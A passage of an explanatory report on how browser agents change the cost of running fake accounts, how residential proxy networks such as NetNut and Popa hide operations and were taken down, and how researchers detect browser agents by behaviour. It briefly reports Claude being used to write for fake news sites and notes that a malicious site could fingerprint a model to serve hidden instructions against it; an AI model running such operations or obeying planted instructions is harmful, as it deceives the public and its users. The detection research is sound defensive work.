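| Hired worker | 5 months | $1 | $2 | $10 | $13 |
| Hired worker | 2.5 months | $2 | $2 | $10 | $14 |
| Agent | 5 months | $1 | $2 | $1 | $4 |
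| Agent | 2.5 months | $2 | $2 | $1 | $5 |

When labour falls from $10 to $1, the total monthly cost falls from $13 to $4. If the platform bans accounts twice as fast, the cost rises by $1 a month in either case, which is an increase of 8% for an operator who hires workers and 25% for one who uses agents.

This only partly helps a platform, because an agent-run account still costs $5, compared with $13 for a worker-run account. To raise the cost back to $13 through bans alone, the platform would have to cut an account's life from five months to half a month. Making accounts ten times as expensive to create and age would have the same effect.

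For bans to raise an operator's costs much, accounts must also be expensive to replace. If an operator skips ageing and pays only ten cents for verification, that adds two cents a month over five months, bringing the cost of an agent-run account to $3.02 a month. Halving the account's life then adds another two cents a month, or less than 1%. A ban does real damage only when the account had something a new one would lack, such as age, friends or followers. Platforms can increase that damage by trusting new accounts less, although this would also burden honest newcomers.

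The sum also treats each account separately, whereas a platform that can link accounts may remove a whole network in a day. It assumes that an agent-run account survives as long as one run by a person. If agents were easier to spot and their accounts lasted only one month, the total would be $8, still less than $13. The sum also leaves out the cost of building the control software. A large network can spread that cost over many accounts, and the Istanbul company that built the Malaysian platform used AI to do much of the programming.

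Higher costs don't necessarily make an operator give up. Meta has spent years removing accounts and adverts belonging to Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian influence campaign it tracks. Its operators have moved from a single high-volume operation to a series of smaller ones, including some aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta concludes that, in general, disruption tends to displace threats and rarely eliminates them.

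### What browser agents cost to run

It is unclear whether a dollar a month for labour is realistic. In tests published in 2026, the model cost of a single browsing task ranged from under a cent to more than $10. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. An agent rereads the page in every round, so a long task can use millions of tokens.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as making a purchase, booking an appointment or applying for a job. The test software let the agent do everything up to the final submission, which it blocked so that nobody received a false order. An operator has to pay for failed attempts too, so the last column here divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate.

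| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Approximate cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.51 | 33.3% | $22.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 | $1.02 | 26.1% | $3.90 |
| GLM-5 | $0.64 | 24.2% | $2.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $0.11 | 3.3% | $3.30 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was by far the cheapest per attempt, but it failed so often that GLM-5 was cheaper per completed task. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives only a rough estimate of the cost per completed task, because it assumes that an agent can retry a failed task with the same chance of success. In practice, it may fail the same task every time. The operator also needs a way to tell which attempts failed.

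Failed runs can cost more than successful ones, because an agent that is stuck tends to keep trying. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that when agents worked on a software task, the median failed run consumed 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. The ratio may differ for browsing, but an operator who budgets only for successful runs will underestimate the bill.

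Newer models are more capable than those in the table. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 tasks involving the live web. The two best, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 54.55% of the tasks, and the pass rate over all runs was 32.30%. GPT-6 Sol's pass rate rose from 29.87% at the lowest effort level tested to 45.45% at the highest.

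These pass rates probably understate how well an agent could run a fake account. The tasks included planning trips, comparing products and preparing research, and agents often lost marks for claiming more than their sources supported, which wouldn't matter to someone trolling a comment thread. On the other hand, Huang and colleagues repeated any attempt that crashed or ran out of time until they had a clean run, and an operator would have to pay for those interrupted attempts.

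Costs vary widely among recent models as well. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), last updated in October, compares models on 180 tasks on live websites. The company's own model cost 11 cents per task and scored 72.9 out of 100. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score, 81.3, but cost $1.92 per task, about 17 times as much. GPT-6 Astra cost $10.77 per task and scored 77.9. The scores give credit for partly finished work, so 72.9 doesn't mean the agent completed 73% of the tasks. Browser Use makes agent software, so it has an interest in the result, and it ran its own model in different software from the others.

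Simpler tasks are cheaper and more reliable. In the *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), agents attempted 49 tasks on eight websites. Agents that read screenshots or the page's structure succeeded in 84% to 94% of attempts, depending on the method. The test cost about $176. That is about 7 cents per run if the published total of 2,352 runs is correct, or 12 cents if there were 1,470 runs, the number implied by ten methods with three attempts at each task. Agents succeeded in 97% of attempts, for a fraction of the money, when the website gave them tools for operating it directly, but a social media platform has little reason to offer such tools to a network of fake accounts.

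At 11 cents per task, the hypothetical $1 a month for labour would pay for nine tasks. An account that needed one task a day would cost $3.30 a month with Browser Use's model and about $58 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with the hypothetical $10 for a hired worker. So whether an agent saves money depends on how much each account has to do and how good the work has to be. An operator could also use the agent only for jobs that need judgement and leave routine posting to a script.

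Agents may not save much at the cheap end of the market. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in which €10 bought about 200 fake comments, or five cents each. At 11 cents a task, an agent would cost more than sellers charged before browser agents became common, unless it could leave several comments per task. Agents are likely to save more on work that used to take a person's time and attention, such as keeping up a conversation for weeks in the right language.

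These prices may not hold for long. In an undated post, apparently from around the end of 2025, Browser Use put a simple browsing task at under two cents. It described cost and speed as "largely solved" and reliability as "the biggest pain point". Some criminals don't pay the listed price. Anthropic describes an attacker who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks. An operator who runs a downloaded model pays for computers and electricity rather than for each token.

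### What agents do not supply

An agent can fill in a sign-up form but can't create the phone number the form asks for, so operators still have to pay for identities. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that required a phone code or a government ID check, so their success rates don't cover the part of sign-up that operators pay vendors to get past. Anti-bot and verification systems frequently blocked the agents even in the remaining tasks. The price of identities could rise if cheap labour led operators to want more accounts than vendors could supply.

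Fraudsters also need a way to receive money. Meta reports that AI has not automated every step of fraud, and that the remaining bottlenecks are mostly in the financial system. Somebody has to set up a business that looks real enough to take payments, move the money without alarming the victim, and launder it afterwards. Meta bases this on its own investigations, mainly in the first half of 2026, and it sees much less of what happens once a victim leaves its platforms. An influence campaign doesn't collect money from its targets, so this obstacle hinders scams more than propaganda.

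An audience can cost far more than the accounts used to reach it. Verifying the 14 accounts in the network from France and Spain would have cost $1.12 at eight cents each, while its operators spent about $21,400 on advertising. If the adverts had brought in all of the Pages' 184,200 followers, each follower would have cost about 12 cents. Cheaper accounts would have saved the operators almost nothing, because nearly all their known spending went on advertising.

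An operation can publish a lot without attracting much of an audience. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 accounts on X promoted them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified had drawn little visible response by the time it stopped the operation.

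An operator can buy engagement to make a post look popular. In the 2022 study, €10 bought 200 comments and could instead have bought 90,000 views or 10,000 likes. Fake views don't persuade anyone directly, but they are worth buying if they lead the platform to show the post to real people. Whether they do depends on how well the platform filters them out. Agents might make the engagement look more natural, but nobody has published a measurement of how many real readers this would bring.

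Anthropic thinks autonomy reduces an attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoff "largely unchanged". It expects this to make more targets worthwhile and to encourage operations with higher volume and less human attention. Anthropic was writing about hackers, but its reasoning applies reasonably well to fake accounts. In the invented example, an account that brings in $50 a month is profitable with either a hired worker or an agent, but one that brings in $5 loses $8 with the worker and earns $1 with the agent.

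Cheap labour should therefore add mostly low-value accounts, perhaps for petty scams or for influencing local elections where nobody would have paid a team of workers to do it. Their payoff could shrink as more of them compete for the same attention. They would also be the most sensitive to enforcement. If the platform halved the life of the $5 account, its monthly cost would rise from $4 to $5 and the operator would earn nothing from it.

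## How do residential proxies hide an operation, and do takedowns of them help?

A residential proxy hides an operation by making each fake account appear to connect from somebody's home. In 2026 police and technology companies cut millions of devices off from several large suppliers of these connections, but at least one proxy company stayed in business by renting devices from its competitors.

### Why websites judged visitors by address

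A website needs each visitor's IP address to send back a page, and the address also reveals which company provides the connection. Most people browse from home, from work or on a phone, while an operator who runs a thousand accounts on rented servers has addresses that belong to a data centre. A site could stop a lot of abuse, and annoy few customers, by distrusting data centres and any address with a bad history. According to *Free Proxies Unmasked* (2024), companies that protect websites still often use an address's reputation to decide whether to allow a connection, and they are less likely to block a home address than one from a data centre.

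Operators use residential proxies to take advantage of that leniency. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, describe the usual route. The customer's request goes to the proxy company's gateway server, which forwards it to a device in a home, called the exit node. The exit node contacts the website and passes the reply back. Most services let the customer choose the country and city, so an operator abroad can appear to be local.

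The IP address the website sees does belong to a household, but someone else is using the connection, so checking the address more carefully doesn't help.

### How homes join a proxy network

A proxy company needs software running on a device in each home it uses. Some people install it knowingly, through apps that pay them to share their bandwidth. Two services that Huang and colleagues studied paid these people 10 to 20 cents per gigabyte relayed and charged proxy customers 80 cents to $7 per gigabyte.

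Many of the people who sign up may not understand the arrangement. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) reports a survey of US consumers by the antivirus company Gen. In it, 17.2% said they used an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth, but only 8.8% of respondents could correctly identify how residential proxies work. After reading an explanation, 76.5% said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic passing through their home.

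Other homes join through a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made component that a developer adds to an app. The proxy company pays the developer a small amount for each installation. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that free VPNs, screensavers and PDF viewers can contain these components. Spur, a company that tracks proxies, checked roughly 3,000 apps in each of LG's and Samsung's television app stores and found proxy components in more than 42% of the LG apps and over a quarter of the Samsung apps. These figures don't show how many televisions had these apps installed.

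Many of the television apps mentioned the proxy in their fine print. But few people will read a legal document using a remote control, and a child who installs a game can sign up the whole household for the proxy. LG and Samsung have since banned such apps (Whittaker, 2026, *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*).

The owners of infected devices get even less choice. Many of these devices are cheap Android boxes advertised as offering hundreds of pay-television channels for a single fee. Claremont Graduate University (2025) lists three ways that devices became part of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet (a group of devices that somebody controls remotely through malicious software). Some came with the software already installed, some downloaded it from a server when first switched on, and others got it from an app in an unofficial store.

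In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that the Chinese company that made the boxes, Videostrong, had added the malware and sold access to criminals. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) adds that the same malware was in karaoke machines and telehealth devices. Infected boxes routinely downloaded components from several proxy companies, so one home's internet connection could supply several competing services.

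### The NetNut case

NetNut was one of the largest residential proxy services. Its parent company, Alarum Technologies, is an Israeli firm listed on Nasdaq. In November 2025 Alarum reported quarterly revenue of $13 million, up 81% in a year, and credited demand from AI developers, who need large amounts of web data to train their models (Alarum Technologies, 2025). Many sites block scraping, the automated collection of such data, when it comes from a data centre.

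The case against NetNut began with scraping traffic that disrupted websites hosted by the security firm Qurium. Qurium investigated in May 2026 and found the traffic spread evenly over more than 1.4 million addresses. It traced the traffic to domains that a Chinese security company had already connected to Popa, a botnet of Android TV boxes. Popa's software keeps a connection open and relays traffic on demand. Qurium identified several dozen domains that controlled it, including one that had belonged to Ninjatech, a company founded by Moishi Kramer, NetNut's vice president of research and development.

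Synthient, another company that tracks proxies, analysed the Popa software and saw NetNut customers' traffic leaving through it. Synthient also examined more than 20 publishers of apps containing Popa and didn't see any of them ask for the user's consent. A third firm, Nokia Deepfield, reported on a VPN app that contained Popa. Krebs on Security published the findings together on 18 June.

Kramer replied that Ninjatech had sold the Popa code about five years earlier and couldn't control what buyers did with it. He said neither he nor NetNut ran the botnet's infrastructure. Alarum called the reports inaccurate, objected to the word "botnet", and said NetNut sought consent from device owners and checked its customers. Spur had found ten days earlier that an individual could buy access without any meaningful check.

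Kramer's account could explain the old code and perhaps the old domain, but not why traffic from NetNut's current customers was passing through Popa devices. Synthient's evidence therefore shows that NetNut used the botnet, although it doesn't by itself show who ran the control servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) goes further and confirms that NetNut supplied the botnet by distributing the software.

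On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of domains, working with the US tax authority's criminal investigators, Google, the network company Lumen and others. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that this disrupted the botnet and the proxy service that depended on it. Google disabled the accounts NetNut had used to control devices, and Android's built-in protection began warning users about apps containing NetNut's components and disabling those apps. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an FBI notice replaced one NetNut website, but the company's main commercial domain stayed online for a time.

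Alarum promised to cooperate fully with the authorities. Globes' *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe* reports that network services stopped and the share price fell. In an update on 13 July, Alarum Technologies (2026) said it still did not know the exact cause of the disruption. It had hired outside investigators, was cutting a third of its staff and was considering whether to restore the service. AIMultiple, a technology research site, notes that no court has tested the allegations.

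### Does the capacity come back?

Popa had already survived one takedown. In July 2025 Google and two security companies acted against BADBOX 2.0, which also took down most of Popa's control domains. Somebody registered several dozen replacements immediately afterwards. By June 2026 Lumen was counting between 1.5 and 2.5 million Popa addresses a day. Without a count from before July 2025, it's unclear how much capacity Popa lost or how quickly it recovered. But seizing a domain doesn't remove the software from a TV box, so anyone who can still reach the box by another route can use it again.

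Proxy companies can also replace lost devices by renting them from each other. In January 2026, Google took legal action against IPIDEA, a China-based service that had offered nearly 10 million devices a day. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that the action removed millions of devices from IPIDEA's pool. IPIDEA stayed in business by reselling other companies' proxies. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, says many customers moved to NetNut. Google Threat Intelligence Group says proxy companies commonly respond to losing a botnet by buying from competitors, and concludes that it has to target several connected companies to have a lasting effect.

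A customer may therefore notice little change even when the total supply has shrunk, so it is hard to judge a takedown by whether a brand is still for sale. A count of working exit nodes before and after would be better evidence, but in its announcement on NetNut, Google said only that it believes the company lost "millions" of devices.

In September, after the seizure, Corrons and Rubín still found NetNut's software on around 474,000 of the Windows computers that Gen protects. Software that can't contact its control server can't work as a proxy, so this figure is a count of installations that NetNut, or someone else, might revive. It leaves out TV boxes, which made up most of Popa.

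The clearest before-and-after figure comes from an older case. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports 78% fewer infected machines a year after the company disrupted the botnet, although its operators had resumed work on some other platforms. A takedown can evidently do lasting damage to one botnet, but the figure doesn't show whether the botnet's customers went elsewhere.

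Losing a proxy service mainly inconveniences someone running fake accounts. The accounts have to log in from unfamiliar addresses, which may prompt a platform to check them, and a lasting shortage of addresses would raise the monthly cost of each account. Action against manufacturers and app stores looks more promising because several proxy companies use the same devices. Google has cut its ties with Videostrong and closed the weakness that let the company load malware when a box first started. This should keep new boxes out of every network that the XCPE malware supplied.

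### How many homes are involved?

Estimates of the size of these networks vary partly because investigators count different things, such as IP addresses, devices or households. One TV box may have many addresses over a year because internet providers reassign them, and several devices in a home may share one address.

The most publicised figure is 20 million US connections, from the non-profit Digital Citizens Alliance and the investigation firm risk3sixty. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, describes it as an estimate of how many connections proxy services collect in a year. The investigators tracked 26 million residential addresses across seven proxy companies over 30 days. Nearly half appeared at more than one company, so adding up the companies' advertised pools would count many addresses more than once.

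Other evidence suggests that 20 million connections represent far fewer than 20 million homes in use at once. The United States accounted for only 6.4% of the addresses that Huang and colleagues found in 2022, and about 3% of those in 911 S5, a proxy botnet of Windows computers that the US Justice Department and foreign police dismantled in 2024. Schneier on Security's *The Justice Department Took Down the 911 S5 Botnet* quotes the department's count of more than 19 million addresses worldwide, including 613,841 in the United States, collected over eight years. Those networks may have had unusually few American devices, but counting the same homes repeatedly could also explain much of the gap.

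| Network | Estimate | What the estimate is based on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetNut, June 2026 | At least 2 million devices | Google's own analysis | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Popa, June 2026 | 1.5 to 2.5 million addresses a day | Lumen's view of internet traffic | Krebs on Security |
| Part of Popa, June 2026 | 750,000 addresses in 24 hours | 26 of at least 359 relay servers, watched by Nokia | Krebs on Security |
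| Two proxy services, 2022 | 2.1 million addresses | 58.5 million test requests sent through the services | Huang and colleagues |
| Seven proxy companies, 2026 | 26 million residential addresses in 30 days | Tracking by the Digital Citizens Alliance and risk3sixty | Muncaster |
| Botnet shut down by Dutch police, May 2026 | At least 17 million devices | Police investigation | Paganini (2026), in *Botnet of 17 Million Devices Dismantled in the Netherlands* |

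Nokia saw 750,000 addresses in a day across the 26 relay servers it watches. If each of Popa's 359 relay servers had its own separate, similar-sized set of addresses, the network would have more than 10 million. But Nokia also estimates that each server handles at least 35,000 clients at once, or 910,000 across the 26, which is more than the number of addresses it saw all day. Either some boxes connect to several servers or several share an address, and the true total could be well below 10 million.

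### What customers use the addresses for

None of these sources measures how much residential proxy traffic comes from fake accounts. Reports on abuse mostly describe scraping, advertising fraud and account theft, which Krebs on Security names as the predominant uses of NetNut. The Dutch cyber security agency's list of abuses, as reported in BGR's *Huge Botnet Linked To Russia Infected Over 10 Million Devices*, includes phishing, credential theft and attacks that flood websites with traffic, but not fake accounts.

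Huang and colleagues came closest to seeing the traffic directly by signing up as suppliers to three bandwidth-sharing services and running exit nodes in the United States and China from June to December 2022. They recorded 116 million connections. Most relayed connections went to popular services such as search engines, shops and social networks. The traffic often came in large bursts. On one day, a single node made 78,405 connections to an AT&T login system.

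The recordings don't show which connections involved fake accounts, because encryption hid nearly everything except the name of the site. Someone connecting to a social network might be copying profiles, breaking into an account or posting as a person who doesn't exist. The researchers could read some of the email, and found 549,424 spam messages aimed at 2.3 million recipients. Email spam is therefore much better documented than fake accounts, but it may not be more common.

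Security companies' statistics have a similar gap. Gen blocked 20.8 million attacks associated with residential proxy networks between January and mid-September 2026, and about a quarter were phishing. Antivirus software looks for threats to the computer it protects, so these figures would probably not include a fake account's political comments.

There is some evidence that influence campaigns use these services. Google saw groups engaged in "information operations" among IPIDEA's users, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026), but did not say what share of users they were. In *Residential Proxies Are a National Security Threat* (2026), Jake Gold calls US residential proxies "the major source of social media manipulation and spam". He has relevant experience from helping launch the social network Bluesky, but he offers no data for the claim.

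Both Gold's view and the emphasis on scraping could be correct. Posting a comment uses very little data, whereas a scraper may download millions of pages, so fake accounts could depend heavily on residential proxies and still make up a tiny part of proxy traffic. They therefore probably contribute little of the industry's income, and the demand that sustains it would continue without them.

### Detecting relayed traffic

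Even when the address is genuine, relaying a connection through a home may affect the timing and size of the packets, the small units in which data travels. Huang and colleagues used these patterns to train programs to recognise proxied traffic. They compared 6,000 relayed connections from their recordings with 11,000 others, including 5,000 from two public collections of ordinary and VPN traffic, and set aside a fifth of the data for testing.

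One program, using only the first five packets, detected 93.0% of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 4.0% of non-relayed connections. Another, using up to 64 packets, detected 88.8% and wrongly flagged 1.9%. In the test, more than 90% of the connections that either program flagged were relayed.

That last result depends on how common proxies are, and they made up about a third of the data. If only 1,000 of a website's 100,000 connections came through a proxy, the five-packet program would catch 930 of them and wrongly flag about 3,920 others, so four out of five flags would be mistakes. With the 64-packet program, about two out of three flags would be mistakes, so banning everyone flagged would mostly hit innocent visitors with either program.

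Results outside the laboratory could be worse. The public collections, one of them from 2016, were recorded on other researchers' networks, so the programs may partly have learned to recognise differences between the recordings. The researchers also propose running their detector on a device, at a company's gateway or at an internet provider, not at the website. The connection between the exit node and the proxy company is visible from those places, whereas a social network receives only the traffic the exit node sends to it.

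Other researchers look for the proxy software itself. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) is about identifying which family of proxy software an Android app contains. It notes that earlier research mostly measured networks and abuse and paid less attention to the apps. This kind of analysis could help an app store remove a proxy component before it reaches a home, but a platform can't use it to check whether a particular visitor is using a proxy.

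### What an address is still worth

Blocking known proxy addresses still works in some settings. Mail servers accepted only about 104,000 of the spam emails in the 2022 recordings. Lists of bad addresses caused 30% of the failures, so they stopped roughly a quarter of all the messages. Mail providers can be strict because few households send email directly from a home connection. A social network can't treat home connections this way because many of its users connect from home.

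Lists of proxy addresses also go out of date. Of the 2.1 million addresses that Huang and colleagues collected, 12% appeared in any of three earlier collections from 2017, 2019 and 2021. The studies covered different services, which explains part of the low figure, but home IP addresses also change. The overlap between companies helps defenders a little, because a list compiled from one service will include many addresses that its competitors sell.

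A block is most likely to hurt the householder, who uses the same IP address at the same time. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that people with an infected device may have their own traffic flagged or blocked. They may not know why. They also face a security risk, because some proxy networks let customers reach other devices in the home.

Where a whole neighbourhood or mobile network shares a few IP addresses, blocking one to stop a fake account could shut out many real users. Several accounts on one address are also normal there. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) examined three African countries where addresses are scarce. Massively shared addresses carried all of the mobile traffic it observed in Mali, 87% in Algeria and 76% in Ethiopia.

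An internet address's good reputation isn't reliable either. In November 2026, Krebs on Security reported that several White House staffers had devices with proxy software. The software let strangers rent the staffers' internet address, which few websites would treat as suspicious.

Network signals can still give a website reason to investigate an account, particularly when an established account suddenly connects through a known proxy. They are much less useful for finding agents, because a legitimate agent on its owner's laptop already has a home IP address, and an agent running a fake account can rent one in the same city. To tell the two apart, a website needs evidence about the browser, the behaviour or the account.

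## Can a website tell a browser agent from a person?

In experiments published in 2026, researchers could tell browser agents from people almost every time by recording how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the pointer. But the agents weren't trying to hide, and the researchers had trained their detectors on the same agents. The detectors did worse on unfamiliar tasks and websites. Even a perfect detector of agents would miss the fake accounts that people run by hand.

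### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues describe their study, FP-Agent, as the first controlled comparison of browser agents with human visitors. It tested seven agents on flight booking, shopping and forum tasks, with 1,000 visits each. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. On their own computers, 56 undergraduates did the same three tasks and produced 546 recordings. Each agent visit went to its own copy of the site at a random address, and the students used separate copies, so the researchers always knew who had made each recording.

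A script on the pages collected 418 features of the browser fingerprint and 50 features of behaviour. The researchers used four-fifths of the recordings, labelled by source, to train a classifier, a program that learned to attribute each recording to one of the seven agents or to the students. They tested it on the remaining fifth.

They report the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine two measures. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The formula is:

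*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72. This is slightly below the ordinary average of 0.75 because F1 falls further below the average as the gap between precision and recall grows. With eight groups, each group gets its own F1 score, and the published figure is the average of those scores. A low average can therefore mean that the classifier confused one agent with another, which matters little if a site only needs to tell agents from people.

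| Evidence | F1, all tasks in training | F1, forum unseen | F1, flight booking unseen | F1, shopping unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The browser fingerprint did worst mainly because three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same kind of machine, so the classifier confused them with each other. It did not confuse students with agents, because no student shared a fingerprint with an agent.

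Wang and colleagues warn that this separation may not hold outside the experiment. The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud. An agent installed on a personal laptop will usually show a website much the same device details as the laptop's owner does. The site can then use the fingerprint to identify the owner, but not to determine whether the owner or the agent is using the laptop.

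### Typing, scrolling and pointing

Behaviour worked better because the agents used web pages in ways that people rarely do. Some filled in a text field all at once, while others typed one key at a time but much faster and more evenly than the students. One agent switched from the first method to the second when instructed to type, so how an agent enters text can depend on its user's instructions.

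Two agents pressed the delete key about as often as the students, so this measure did little to distinguish them from people. The students were presumably fixing mistakes, but one of the agents may have been trying out several versions of an answer.

When the agents scrolled, the page moved in jumps. Agents that seemed to read page code went straight to the target element, while those that seemed to rely on screenshots moved down in short steps. The students generally scrolled for longer and less predictably, but one agent scrolled farther and longer on average than they did.

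Pointer movement was one of the clearest differences. A student's pointer left a continuous, curving trail across the page, while an agent's appeared at the place where it clicked. Kang and colleagues, however, recorded pointer travel for several agents, including versions of Claude and ChatGPT. The two findings may be compatible, because total distance doesn't show whether the pointer followed a path or jumped between clicks. The two studies also tested different products.

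A website can use pointer movement as evidence only if the visitor uses a pointer. Phone users don't, and people who navigate with a keyboard or screen reader may hardly move one. A detector that treats missing pointer movement as proof of an agent would also flag these people.

The order in which a visitor does things can also help distinguish agents from people. Kang and colleagues built a seven-page site. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel, and two of their six agents found and clicked it. Four agents skipped the final page in all 30 of their runs, which the researchers attribute to the agents planning the whole route before starting. These patterns depend heavily on the site, so a forum or a social network would have to find its own.

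An agent has to wait while its model works out the next step. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested whether four measures based on these pauses help detect agents, and found that a detector caught just as many without these measures.

### Unfamiliar tasks and familiar machines

Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on two tasks and tested it on the third to see whether what it had learned applied to new tasks. The behavioural score fell to 0.63 when the third task was flight booking. The tasks require different actions, since a booking form has many short fields and menus while the forum task involves writing one long reply. The averages don't show how many of the new errors were mix-ups between people and agents and how many were between one agent and another.

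When the classifier used both behaviour and fingerprints, its score never fell below 0.93. Wang and colleagues conclude that fingerprints make detection more robust, but the design of the experiment probably raised the score. The agents used the same few computers and cloud services in training and in the test, so the classifier could recognise the machine even when the behaviour was unfamiliar. On the open web, the same agent would run on computers that were not in the training data. The scores for behaviour alone are therefore a more cautious estimate of what a website could expect.

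*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) reports better results on unseen tasks. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits by 12 people, six kinds of simple bot and three kinds of agent. On tasks they had not trained on, four classifiers sorted an average of 95.8% of visits correctly. This test was easier than FP-Agent's because the classifiers had only three broad groups to choose from and every task involved shopping.

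A website also has to decide before the visitor leaves. FP-Agent's combined score levelled off after about a minute of activity. The score based on behaviour alone took about three minutes to level off, by which time most of the agents had finished their task. Kang and colleagues found that connection evidence was more useful at the start of a visit, and that behaviour became more useful as it accumulated. Their combined score passed 0.6 after three requests to the server.

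### Which agent is it, and which model?

Kang and colleagues tried to identify the particular agent behind a visit. They compared six agents with 30 people and three crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages by following links. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits. A classifier using only behaviour identified every agent and every person correctly. The crawlers left no behaviour to analyse because they don't run the scripts on a page.

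Connection evidence was much worse at identifying individual agents. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT connected so similarly that the classifier failed to recognise a single Gemini visit from either the encryption settings or the request headers (the information a browser sends with each request). People seemed easy to recognise from the same evidence, with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.95.

Those two scores are hard to interpret because all 30 volunteers used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. This kept the volunteers' own internet addresses out of the records, but it meant the classifier could succeed by learning to recognise that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal the source of a visit, the score for people fell to 0.84 on encryption settings and 0.94 on request headers, while the behavioural result stayed perfect.

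Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify which language model was controlling a browser agent. They connected 14 models to the same browser harness and gave each model 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. Their classifier used 41 features describing what the agent did on the page and when, with no information about the device or the connection.

The paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for one model on one set of tasks. The average across all the models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the tasks, and the lowest score for any model was 0.45. Random guessing would score about 0.07, so the models clearly left recognisable traces. But the traces changed with the surroundings:

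| Difference between training and test | Average F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Different set of tasks on the same website | 0.41 to 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Different website | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Different harness, six models only | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.17 |

The result disappeared when the harness changed. The harness determines which actions are available and the model selects among them, so the classifier had learned to recognise particular combinations of harness and model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained it on examples from both harnesses, the average score recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81.

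A platform could therefore keep up with new agents fairly cheaply by collecting examples of each one. Gathering all the main recordings took about three days and $2,890 in fees for the commercial models, and retraining the classifier took seconds. But a platform can't collect examples from an agent that runs on an operator's private harness, because no one else has the software.

The researchers also tested whether a classifier could detect visits from a model it had not been trained on. They used a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, a modest improvement on chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it. When it was left out of the training data, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, because its visits looked like those of models the classifier had been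 trained on.

More capable models were not noticeably harder to identify. Across the 14 models, there was almost no correlation between accuracy on a set of Wikipedia questions and the F1 score for identifying the model. UI-TARS, a small model, answered 3% of the questions correctly and had an F1 score of 0.90. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and had an F1 score of 0.69, but Qwen3.5-27B answered 63% correctly and was the easiest to identify, at 0.97. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and stronger models have appeared since.

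None of this work shows whether a visitor is human. Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed the website already knew the visitor was an agent, and their data include no human visitors. Their main concern is the safety of the agent's user. A malicious site that recognises the model could choose hidden instructions known to work against it, while showing every other visitor a normal page.

### What a perfect score leaves open

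A detector can score perfectly on a small group of people and still make rare mistakes. If it makes no errors in a given number of independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number. Kang and colleagues had 30 volunteers, so their detector could still wrongly flag up to about 10% of people. FP-Agent's test set contained about 109 human recordings, which lowers the limit to just under 3%. The real uncertainty is larger because each student made several recordings.

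Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample of internet users. Older people, people with a tremor and people who dictate their messages might type or point differently. Students were a reasonable choice for an experiment meant to establish whether agents and people differ at all, but a platform that plans to lock accounts needs to know how the detector classifies its least typical users.

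FP-Agent also covers only seven agents. It has one category for each and one for people, so it must put an unfamiliar agent in a category where it doesn't belong. It might label the agent as a different one, which would still reveal the automation, or as a person. Updates can also change an agent's browser fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent's varied during the experiment, probably because OpenAI was updating the software.

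Wang and colleagues also used every agent as its maker supplied it. They conclude that current agents don't actively avoid detection by default, but the study doesn't show how well the same signals work on an agent that somebody has disguised.

### Detection on real websites

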